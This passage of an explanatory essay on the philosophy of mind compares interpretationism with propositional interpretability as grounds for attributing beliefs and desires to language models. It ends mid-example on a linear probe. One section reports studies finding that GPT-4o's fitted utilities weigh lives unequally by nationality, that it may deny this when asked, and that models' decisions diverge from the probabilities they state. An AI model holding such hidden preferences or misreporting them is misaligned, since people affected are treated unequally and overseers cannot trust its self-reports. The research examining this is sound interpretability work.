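# Interpretationism and propositional interpretability as grounds for attributing mental states

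## Propositional attitudes and what grounds an attribution of them

Interpretationism and propositional interpretability are two approaches to working out what a system believes and wants. Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that to have a belief or desire is to be best interpreted as having it, usually on the evidence of behaviour. Propositional interpretability is a research programme in which researchers explain an AI system's behaviour in terms of its beliefs and goals, and look for those states mainly in its internal computation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) named the programme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, though he notes that researchers were already doing such work under other labels.

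Suppose a language model (a program that generates text) can also run commands on a computer, and someone asks it where the budget file is. The model outputs the sentence "The budget is in the archive folder", then opens that folder, copies the file and attaches it to an email. One person may think this behavior already justifies saying that the model believes the budget is in the archive folder, since the attribution makes good sense of everything the model did. Another may want somebody to look inside the model first and find a state that carries the file's location and steers the commands. They might disagree about what a belief is, or they might have a much smaller disagreement, only about how to find one.

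### The proposition and the attitude

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard template for reporting them as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude, and P is a sentence that expresses a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. In the file case, the subject is the model, the candidate attitude is belief, and the proposition is that the budget is in the archive folder.

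Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions. On one common view, a proposition is a structure made up of concepts, much as a sentence is made up of words. On another, it is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematics is awkward for the possible-worlds view. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 has the same content as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, and nobody could hold one without the other. The choice of view also affects how we attribute beliefs to machines. "The budget is in the archive folder" and "the archive folder contains the budget" are true in the same worlds, so on the possible-worlds view, anyone who attributes one of these beliefs to the model also attributes the other. If propositions have structure, there may be two beliefs to check for.

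A few attitudes matter most for explaining action. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and to desire it is to want it to be true. Credence is the numerical counterpart of belief, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. One standard measure of it, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the most that a subject would pay for a bet worth 1 unit if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Somebody who thinks the proposition three times as likely to be true as false has a credence of 0.75 and should pay up to 75 cents for a one-dollar bet. Utility is the numerical counterpart of desire, but it has no obvious absolute scale, and Chalmers suggests that it may just be a matter of preferring one thing to another. To intend a proposition is to be set on making it true by one's own action. To suppose it is to adopt it for the sake of argument, as when one works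 out what would follow if it were raining.

Equating belief with high credence faces a well-known difficulty. Someone with a ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still rationally treat the matter as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, though their credence in that is much lower. So even an accurate measure of a model's credences might not settle whether the model believes anything.

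If we know the proposition but not the attitude, we can predict little about what a system will do. In Chalmers's example, a system that believes a disaster such as an earthquake or a war has happened is in a very different state from one that has the disaster as a goal. We can predict even less if we know only which concepts are active. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the proposition could be that the system should kill humans or that it should not.

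Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so someone with a false belief has made a mistake, but someone with an unfulfilled desire has not made a mistake in that way. In the file case, suppose some state inside the model represents the budget as being in the archive folder, and the folder turns out to be empty. If the state is a belief, the model should drop it and search elsewhere. If it is a goal, the model should find the budget and move it into the folder. If it is a supposition, the empty folder need not change anything. The state has the same content in all three cases and differs only in its role in the system.

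Many philosophers and cognitive scientists define the attitudes by such roles, a position called functionalism. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) divide the role of belief into its typical causes, its effects on other mental states, and the actions it leads to. Evidence typically produces a belief. The believer then treats its content as settled when reasoning about related matters, and acts in ways that would satisfy their desires if the content were true. For the model and its file, a folder listing would have caused the state, and the model would have relied on that state in planning the email and opened the archive folder because its job was to send the budget.

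It is controversial whether any of this counts as "belief" in a machine. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe positions ranging from the charge that attributing attitudes to language models is a category mistake to full realism about them. Chalmers postpones the dispute by proposing *generalized propositional attitudes*, which play belief-like or desire-like roles but do not require a mind. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This seems a sensible policy for the file case, where the interesting question is whether the model has a state with the right content and role, and we can ask that without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

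### Weights, activations and two ways of having an attitude

A language model is an artificial neural network, and very little about such networks is needed here. The input is text, which the system first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns into lists of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of simple units. As Millière and Buckner explain, each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum:

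*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Here the *x*'s are the unit's inputs, the *w*'s are its weights, and *a* is its activation, which it passes to the next layer. The whole network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. To let a model act, engineers connect it to software that treats some of its output as commands.

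During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over a huge number of examples until the network predicts text well. Engineers then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In ordinary use afterwards, the weights stay fixed, but the activations are computed anew for every input, so a question about the budget produces a different pattern of activations from a question about Paris.

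Philosophers distinguished dispositional beliefs from occurrent ones long before there were language models. Most people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. This belief is dispositional (or standing) because they hold it even when it isn't active. It becomes occurrent when it comes to mind, for instance when they answer a quiz question. Chalmers, who prefers to call occurrent beliefs judgments, places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights.

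His assignment fits facts that a model learned in training, but it fits the budget file less well. That file was not in the training data and appears only in a folder listing earlier in the conversation. While the network processes the listing, its activations can carry the file's location. Between replies the network need not be running, and its weights hold no trace of the file. Yet the model will give the right answer again if somebody asks, because the system feeds the earlier conversation back in as input. If the model has a standing belief about the budget file between replies, the weights and the saved text seem to sustain it jointly, and somebody who searched only the weights would not find it.

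### What makes an attribution true, and what makes it reasonable

"Ground" has two meanings here. The constitutive ground of an attribution is whatever makes it true that the system has the attitude, and the evidential ground is whatever gives us reason to think so. When a patient has a viral infection, for example, the virus in their cells makes it true that they are infected, while their cough and test result are evidence of the infection, and either can mislead.

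In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a given belief is like whether they have a virus, an objective fact about their insides that an observer can often guess well. The second view, which he called interpretationism "if we absolutely had to give it a name", treats the question as more like whether someone has style or talent, which it is natural to call a matter of interpretation. Dennett added that no serious theorist held either view, put so baldly. His own position combined them. He held that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", as quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about his work, but that one can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. The name stuck, though many philosophers write "interpretivism", and some "interpretationalism", for the same family of views.

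Almost everyone accepts that behaviour is good evidence of belief. If the model opens the archive folder whenever it needs the budget, that is a reason to attribute to it the belief that the budget is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the dispute as whether being disposed overall to act as though a proposition is true amounts to believing it, or is only an outward sign of believing it. Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists entirely in a pattern of behaviour that an interpreter can make sense of by attributing the belief.

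Interpretationists often use an imaginary interpreter to ask what constitutes a person's mental states. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from scratch what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize that question. He denied that he was asking about evidence, although the story can suggest it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who are critics of the view, also take it to require an account of what constitutes belief and desire in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

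Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to Dennett and Davidson the conjecture that, a priori, there is no gap between our best judgements about what a subject believes and what the subject really believes. The conjecture leaves the order of explanation open. Ideal interpreters might perfectly detect beliefs that exist independently of them, or what a subject believes might depend on interpretation. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, says explicitly that interpretivists hold the second view. On this view, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, because an interpreter makes someone a believer, whether or not everything that person believes can be discovered.

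One can infer beliefs from behaviour without accepting interpretationism. Millière and Buckner describe a position "adjacent to interpretationism" on which we are warranted in attributing attitudes to a language model, without any evidence about its internals, if doing so best explains its coherent and apparently goal-directed output. Warrant concerns evidence, so one could accept that inference and still think that the belief itself is an inner state, which the behaviour happens to reveal.

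### The usual rival, and why one can accept both approaches

The usual alternative to interpretationism as an account of belief is representationalism. On this view, a subject believes a proposition just in case it has an internal representation with that content, and the representation plays a belief-like role. The subject must be able to call it up for relevant inferences and use it in choosing means to ends. Philosophers sometimes describe such a representation as a sentence in the "belief box". The box is a metaphor, and the representations need not be sentences. Jerry Fodor thought they were sentences in an inner language of thought, while others have compared them to maps.

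A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement between interpretationists and representationalists. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His actual and potential behaviour is perfectly normal by human standards. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though no one knows what is in his head. An interpretationist can accept this attribution without reservation. For a representationalist it is a well-supported guess, which would be false if Rudolfo had no internal representations of the right sort.

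Representationalists have their own difficulty with beliefs that are not stored. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, and so on without end, but nobody has a separate representation for each of these beliefs. The common reply is that a subject believes such things implicitly, because they follow quickly and easily from something the subject does represent. Quickness is a matter of degree, so this reply makes the boundary of what a subject believes vague. The model that locates the budget in the archive folder presumably also believes implicitly that the budget is not in the music folder, and we should not expect a separate pattern of activations for that belief.

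Propositional interpretability concerns the evidence for attributing propositional attitudes. Chalmers describes the task as working out a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its environment. His long-range goal is "thought logging", a running record of those attitudes. The task requires some theory of what gives an internal state its content, because weights and activations are not labelled with their contents. The programme is not committed to any one such theory, and Chalmers counts interpretivist theories among the candidates.

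A person can accept both interpretationism and propositional interpretability. An interpretationist may hold that the overall pattern of what a model does and would do makes it true that the model believes the budget is in the archive folder. They may still examine its activations to help predict the rest of that pattern, since nobody can observe more than a small part of it. A representationalist may rely on behaviour alone when the internals are out of reach, as people do with one another every day. The two views differ when a reading of the activations indicates a belief that the budget is in the trash, but nothing the model does or would do, in any circumstances, fits that belief. The interpretationist has to conclude that the reading was wrong. The representationalist can ask whether the model has the belief and something keeps it from showing, although a state so completely cut off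 from action would hardly play the role that representationalists themselves require of a belief.

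## How interpretationism derives beliefs and desires from behaviour

Interpretationists need a way to find the best interpretation of a system. Roughly, an interpreter records what the system does and in what circumstances, then proposes a set of beliefs and desires that might have led to that behaviour. They score the proposal by how well it fits the record, how rational the system would be with those attitudes, and how charitable it is, meaning how far it makes the system right about its surroundings and gives it desires that make sense for it. They then try other proposals and keep the one that scores best.

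Fitting the behaviour isn't enough to justify an interpretation, as the model that emailed the budget shows. It may have wanted to send the budget and believed that the budget was in the archive folder. Or it may have wanted to send the holiday schedule and believed that the file called "budget" contained the schedule. Both proposals fit everything the model did and make its actions sensible given what it wanted. But somebody had just asked it for the budget, and nothing in the folder listing suggested that the file contained anything else, so the second proposal adds a strange desire and an unexplained mistake. The interpreter can also collect more behaviour, for example by asking for the holiday schedule and seeing which file the model opens.

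In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues that interpreters need some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe. Without one, they could make any behaviour seem rational by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires, and the attribution would be uninformative. Predictability isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs either, since many perfectly predictable systems have none.

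The record of behaviour must also cover varied situations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing a proposition from merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, whatever she believes. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings. To tell them apart, an interpreter has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe how the behaviour changes.

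### Quine, Davidson and Dennett

W. V. Quine described an especially austere version of the procedure in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has had contact with, so there is no dictionary or bilingual helper. He called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses it means something like "There's a rabbit", then repeats the word as a question on various occasions and notes when speakers assent and when they dissent, having first guessed which sounds or gestures count as assent. If speakers assent when a rabbit is in view and dissent when none is, the linguist keeps the translation.

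Quine wanted a manual for translating sentences and doubted that talk of beliefs belonged in strict science, but he still needed a rule of charity. If a translation implies that speakers sincerely accept an obvious contradiction, the linguist should suspect the translation, because silliness beyond a certain point is "less likely than bad translation".

Donald Davidson extended the project to belief. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), his interpreter starts from the fact that a speaker holds a sentence true, which the interpreter can often tell without knowing what the sentence means. In his example, Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. Many such observations support the hypothesis that "Es regnet" is true, when a German speaker says it, if and only if it is raining nearby.

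Kurt holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. The same observation would fit if "Es regnet" meant that the sun was shining and Kurt wrongly believed that it was. Davidson proposed assuming that Kurt is mostly right about such things and working out the meanings on that assumption. Once the interpreter roughly knows the meanings, he can identify particular beliefs, including false ones.

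Charity sometimes means reinterpreting people's words instead of attributing a mistaken belief to them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson describes watching a ketch sail by with a friend, who admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands, so the friend might have misjudged its position. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more plausibly uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, and is not mistaken about the boat. Davidson thought that interpreters have to be charitable, because if we took someone to be wrong about nearly everything to do with boats, we would lose our reason for thinking that their beliefs were about boats. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, read both Davidson and Lewis as making coherence a precondition for attributing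 any beliefs.

Dennett's version doesn't require the subject to speak. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the interpreter starts by treating the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world and its experience, and what it ought to want, given its purpose or needs. They then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. The strategy works well against a chess computer. A player who assumes that the program wants to win and can see the board will predict many of its moves by looking for the best move available, without knowing anything about the code.

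Dennett builds charity into his proposal, since the interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that the system should have and revises these attributions only when the predictions fail. Davidson uses charity mainly to separate belief from meaning, and it would be less useful for interpreting a subject without a language.

The interpreter whose verdict makes an attribution true is an ideal one, not an actual person. Davidson came to say that the facts about what a speaker means and believes are the facts that a fully informed interpreter could learn. Dennett, too, took belief to be an objective matter, and Lewis's interpreter knew all the physical facts. Actual people make mistakes. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that turned users' sentences back into questions, persuaded some of them that it understood what they wrote. If actual interpretations were enough, ELIZA would have gained beliefs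 whenever it fooled somebody. A researcher with a finite record can only estimate what the ideal interpreter would conclude.

### From one bet to a whole pattern of preferences

Decision theory provides an exact version of the procedure, in which preferences between options are the behaviour to explain. Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving £6 for sure and a bet that pays £10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Let *c* be its credence in rain and *u* its utility function. If the agent values a bet by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible payoffs weighted by their credences, then indifference means that

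*u*(£6) = *c* × *u*(£10) + (1 − *c*) × *u*(£0).

If each pound is worth the same to the agent whatever the weather, we can replace the utilities with the number of pounds. This gives 6 = 10*c, so the agent's credence in rain is 0.6.

The calculation depends on the assumption about what the pounds are worth to the agent. Frank Ramsey showed in *Truth and Probability* (1926) how an interpreter could work this out from further choices. The interpreter first finds something like a coin toss, which the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If the agent is indifferent between winning £10 on heads and winning £10 on tails, its credence in heads is one half, and the interpreter can use the coin to measure utility. The interpreter sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of £10 at 1. If the agent values a coin toss for £10 exactly as much as £4 for sure, then £4 has a utility of 0.5.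 If it also values a coin toss between £4 and £10 exactly as much as £6 for sure, then £6 has a utility of 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1. For this agent, indifference between £6 and the rain bet indicates a credence in rain of 0.75 rather than 0.6.

Davidson took Ramsey's method as a model in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974). A choice depends on both credence and utility, just as holding a sentence true depends on both belief and meaning. In both cases, the interpreter needs a way to fix one factor to solve for the other.

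A representation theorem generalizes the trick to everything the agent might choose between. The best known is due to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it will choose as if it had a definite credence in every relevant event and a definite utility for every outcome, and always preferred the option with the higher expected utility. Within that framework, the preferences fix the credences exactly, and they fix the utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. "Coherent enough" covers several conditions. In plain words, the main ones are:

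- For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
- If it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it prefers *x* to *z* (transitivity).
- If two bets pay the same when it stays dry, only their payoffs when it rains should decide between them. Someone who prefers the first of two bets when both pay £2 in dry weather should still prefer it when both pay £50 in dry weather.
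- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state of the world. This fails for umbrellas, unless we count "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in the sun" as separate outcomes.
- If it would rather stake a £10 prize on rain than on snow, it would rather stake a £100 prize on rain too.
- A small enough chance of any outcome, however wonderful or terrible, never reverses a preference.

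An interpretationist can read Savage's theorem as a recipe, since interpretationists are looking for credences and utilities that account for every choice of a rational agent. Other philosophers will put more weight on the words "as if", because Savage proved nothing about what goes on inside the agent. In practice nobody meets all of the theorem's conditions, and violations are common, so researchers who apply the recipe to people or machines look for the credences and utilities that fit best and allow for some noise.

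### Novel names and the case for attitudes in language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make an interpretationist case for attributing attitudes to language models. Their test is whether the hypothesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions explains its behaviour well. A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions that are easy to derive and cover a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground has hardly any predictive power, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. If we say that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, won't want more after three cups, and will probably want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to predict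 when she will go to the café.

Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a language model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, it is likely to answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of these answers would appeal to training data and billions of weights, but we can predict them much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. Attributing beliefs can also help when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, attributing beliefs about Lu would no longer help us predict them, and a model that behaved like this on every subject would have no beliefs.

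Interpretationism attributes beliefs and intentions based on patterns in a system's overall behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald state that it doesn't require these states to have particular internal correlates, such as a particular neuron, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. They also expect that better interpretability won't undermine the case for attributing such states to models, much as neuroscience has not stopped anyone from attributing beliefs to people. This seems right as long as the internal explanations stay complicated. But by their own criteria, competing explanations matter, and ELIZA fails because a simple account of it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than any set of beliefs does. If somebody found an equally simple account of a modern model, the case for attributing beliefs and intentions to it would weaken.

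Their argument from novel reference is more specific. It targets what they call *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in a model's text must derive from text that people wrote. They defend the view for most of what models produce. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because it traces back to an author who referred to him, and a new sentence made of old words can inherit its meaning in a similar but more complicated way.

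But models can also make up names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical figure and state true facts about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Nobody had used it for him before (they stipulate this as a condition of success), so it can't have inherited its reference from the training data. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. The named parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

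On a standard theory of naming, which goes back to Saul Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If the model has intentions, that theory covers the new names without any changes. If it has none, the intention has to come from a human. Lederman and Mahowald look for one in four places:

- The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply it. But models that never went through this stage also produce apparently meaningful text.
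- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer. But if one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever the description fits. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random text generator had happened to write the prompt.
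- The readers might give the name its reference. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have developed a theory of this kind, on which we should interpret text in whatever way gives its reader the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the best reply, but they object that it counts too much as language. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, yet the croak still wouldn't mean "rain" in English.

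Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that the problem should raise our confidence that models have attitudes. That seems about the right strength for the conclusion, because the argument relies on the intuition that "Marion Starlight" really refers to someone. One could deny this while granting that most of a model's text has meaning, and they admit some sympathy with that reply. The argument doesn't depend on interpretationism, since a representationalist who thought that models had the right internal states could explain the new names equally well. Interpretationism adds a relatively undemanding way for a model to have the intention.

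Lederman and Simon Goldstein later gave a more demanding formulation in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025), as quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). On their account, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" from the hypothesis that it is rational and has those attitudes. This adds rationality to the definition and requires specific attitudes rather than attitudes in general. One can therefore test it by choosing a particular credence or utility, deriving what a rational agent with that attitude would do, and checking what the model does.

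### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this kind of fitting to look for desires. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and asked each model which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and in both orders, because models, like people, sometimes change their answer when the wording or order changes. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

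Their statistical model gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which measures how much the utility fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and a variance of 0.5 each, for instance, the formula gives Φ(1), and the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to part of the data and tested them on the rest. A good fit means that one ranking, plus some noise, accounts for the choices.

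The fit improved steadily as language models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with 25% for coin-flip choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes, even when nobody told them the odds. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the probability-weighted average of their utilities for the individual candidates. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

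Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much utility GPT-4o attached to saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated which numbers would be equally good. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The researchers note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. An interpretationist has to account for the denial as well, because it is also behaviour.

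The low rate of cycles is good evidence of transitivity. The evidence for completeness is less direct, because Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively models chose, and an agent that is indifferent between two options still satisfies completeness. The larger limitation is that nearly all of the choices were answers to questions about imaginary outcomes, and the model got nothing by choosing one over another. The free answers help a little, but they are also only text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that large models answer such questions from something like a single ranking, but it leaves open whether the same ranking would guide a model that could run commands and spend money.

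### Fitting credences to a model's answers

Work in 2026 applied similar methods to credences. The probability a model reports when asked might have nothing to do with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to check this using medical diagnosis. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to choose an action. Suppose the model reports 30% for a large group of patients but orders a test for only half of them, and that half turns out to be ill more often than the rest. Then its decisions drew on information that its reported probability left out. Yamin and colleagues also required that as the reported probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient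 is ill.

They proved that if a model's behaviour fails either requirement, no agent in a broad class of roughly rational agents could hold the reported probabilities as its real credences and act as the model does. Their only assumption about the agent's values was that its utilities depend solely on the action and the patient's true condition. Without that restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent simply likes doing whatever it did for each patient. The principle of charity serves the same purpose in the philosophical versions. Every model's reported probabilities left something out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had similarly reported that models' decisions about accepting contracts were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success.

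Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a model has one hidden credence *z* about each case, and that every answer it gives, including the reported probability, is a noisy sign of *z*. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, ratings and yes-or-no decisions. In some prompts they also told the model when to act, by giving it a probability threshold, how bad each kind of error would be, or the odds of a bet. Some of these instructions are equivalent for a rational agent. For example, if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, the agent should order the test whenever its credence in disease is above one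 third.

Like Yamin and colleagues, they had to limit how *z* could relate to the answers, since a single number can in principle encode any behaviour at all. For a yes-or-no decision *j* they used

logit Pr(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ are numbers fitted to the data. For illustration, suppose that *α*ⱼ is 2.08 and *β*ⱼ is 3. Then a credence of one third makes "yes" as likely as "no", a credence of 0.5 makes "yes" about 89% likely, and a credence of 0.2 makes it about 11% likely. The larger *β*ⱼ is, the closer the model comes to deciding by a sharp threshold.

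They then inferred *z* from some of a model's answers about a case and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, they stayed accurate even for a kind of instruction or a domain not used in the fitting. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

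This is probably the closest anyone has come to carrying out the philosophers' interpretationist procedure on a language model, though it covers only questions with two possible answers. The interpreter records many responses, proposes one credence, requires it to guide choices in a roughly rational way, and tests it on behaviour they haven't yet seen. By Goldstein and Lederman's standard, that is a good reason to attribute these particular credences to the most capable models. The evidence about desires is weaker because in many of their prompts Smolin and Wilder told the model what to aim for.

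The procedure also assumes that the interpreter knows whose behaviour they are recording. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then made several copies of the conversation and questioned each copy separately. They found that the credences changed meaningfully as the model reasoned. A credence may therefore belong to a model in the middle of a particular conversation rather than to the model itself. Wilder raises the same problem about personas. If prompts can make one model behave like several characters whose answers don't fit together, an interpreter might attribute coherent beliefs to each character or conclude that the model is a single confused agent.

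## How propositional interpretability derives beliefs from activations

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's hidden credence from its answers. Anyone with access to the network can also record the activations behind those answers. Chalmers defines the task of propositional interpretability by adapting Lewis's problem about Karl. The interpreter starts from the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its environment, instead of the physical facts about a person. Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task", and we lack the knowledge of Karl's brain that it would require. Interpreting an AI system is closer to a real-life task, because researchers can read nearly every number in the network and rerun it in whatever circumstances they choose.

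The environment matters because systems with identical activations can have different beliefs. Suppose two computers with identical folder listings each run a copy of the model that emailed the budget. The copies' activations match, but each copy's belief is about the file on its own computer, and the two files may contain different budgets. An interpreter who knows where each copy is running can say which file its belief is about, and one who doesn't know can use a description, such as "the budget in this computer's archive folder". Chalmers similarly suggests that an interpreter could describe water as "the clear liquid around here".

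### Thought logging

A thought logger would be a second system that takes in these facts and outputs a running list of the first system's attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a system has the goal of winning a chess game and judges, with credence 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then has the goal of moving the queen there, and does so. The proposition that it moves its queen to f8 appears as the condition in a judgment, as a goal and as a description of the system's action.

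No log could be complete, because there is no limit to the number of implicit beliefs, such as those about the number of planets. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting researchers search for the attitudes they care about. He would also like logs to include the reasons for attitudes, for example by linking the goal of moving the queen to the goal of winning and the judgment about f8. He would like them to show which internal mechanisms are responsible for each attitude, too. He expected the project to take decades.

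### Information and use

To fill in an entry, a researcher needs a psychosemantics, which is a theory of what gives internal states their content. Chalmers identifies two principles that many of these theories use.

According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a particular angle is in view, so they represent edges at that angle. Theories differ over which conditions are relevant. Some use the conditions in the system's present environment, while teleological theories use those in the environment where it evolved or learned. Teleological theories make it easier to explain mistakes. Suppose a state correlated with archived files throughout training but correlates with deleted files on one user's badly organised computer. On a teleological theory, the state may still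 represent files as archived, and so misrepresent the deleted ones.

According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards. If amplifying a unit's activity makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. Chalmers classes interpretivist theories as use theories because they start from what a system does. But a researcher can also apply the principle to one small part of a network by altering that part and watching what changes.

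Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough on its own. The information principle works well for perception, but it is hard to say what a state representing addition or democracy would have to correlate with. The use principle handles abstract concepts better but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has. In the file case, a researcher would look for an activation pattern that appears when the listing shows the budget in the archive folder and disappears when it doesn't, then change the pattern and see whether the model opens a different folder.

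### A probe worked by hand

Researchers usually find such a pattern with a probe, a small classifier that extracts one chosen piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for the budget file, they show the model many folder listings, some with the budget in the archive folder and some with it elsewhere. They record the activations for each listing and label them "true" or "false". An algorithm then finds the weights and the constant (or bias) that best separate the two groups. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

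Suppose that on a new listing the activations are *h* = (2, −1), and that training gave the probe weights *w* = (1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5. The probe's score is

*s* = (1 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 0.5 = 1.

The logistic function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

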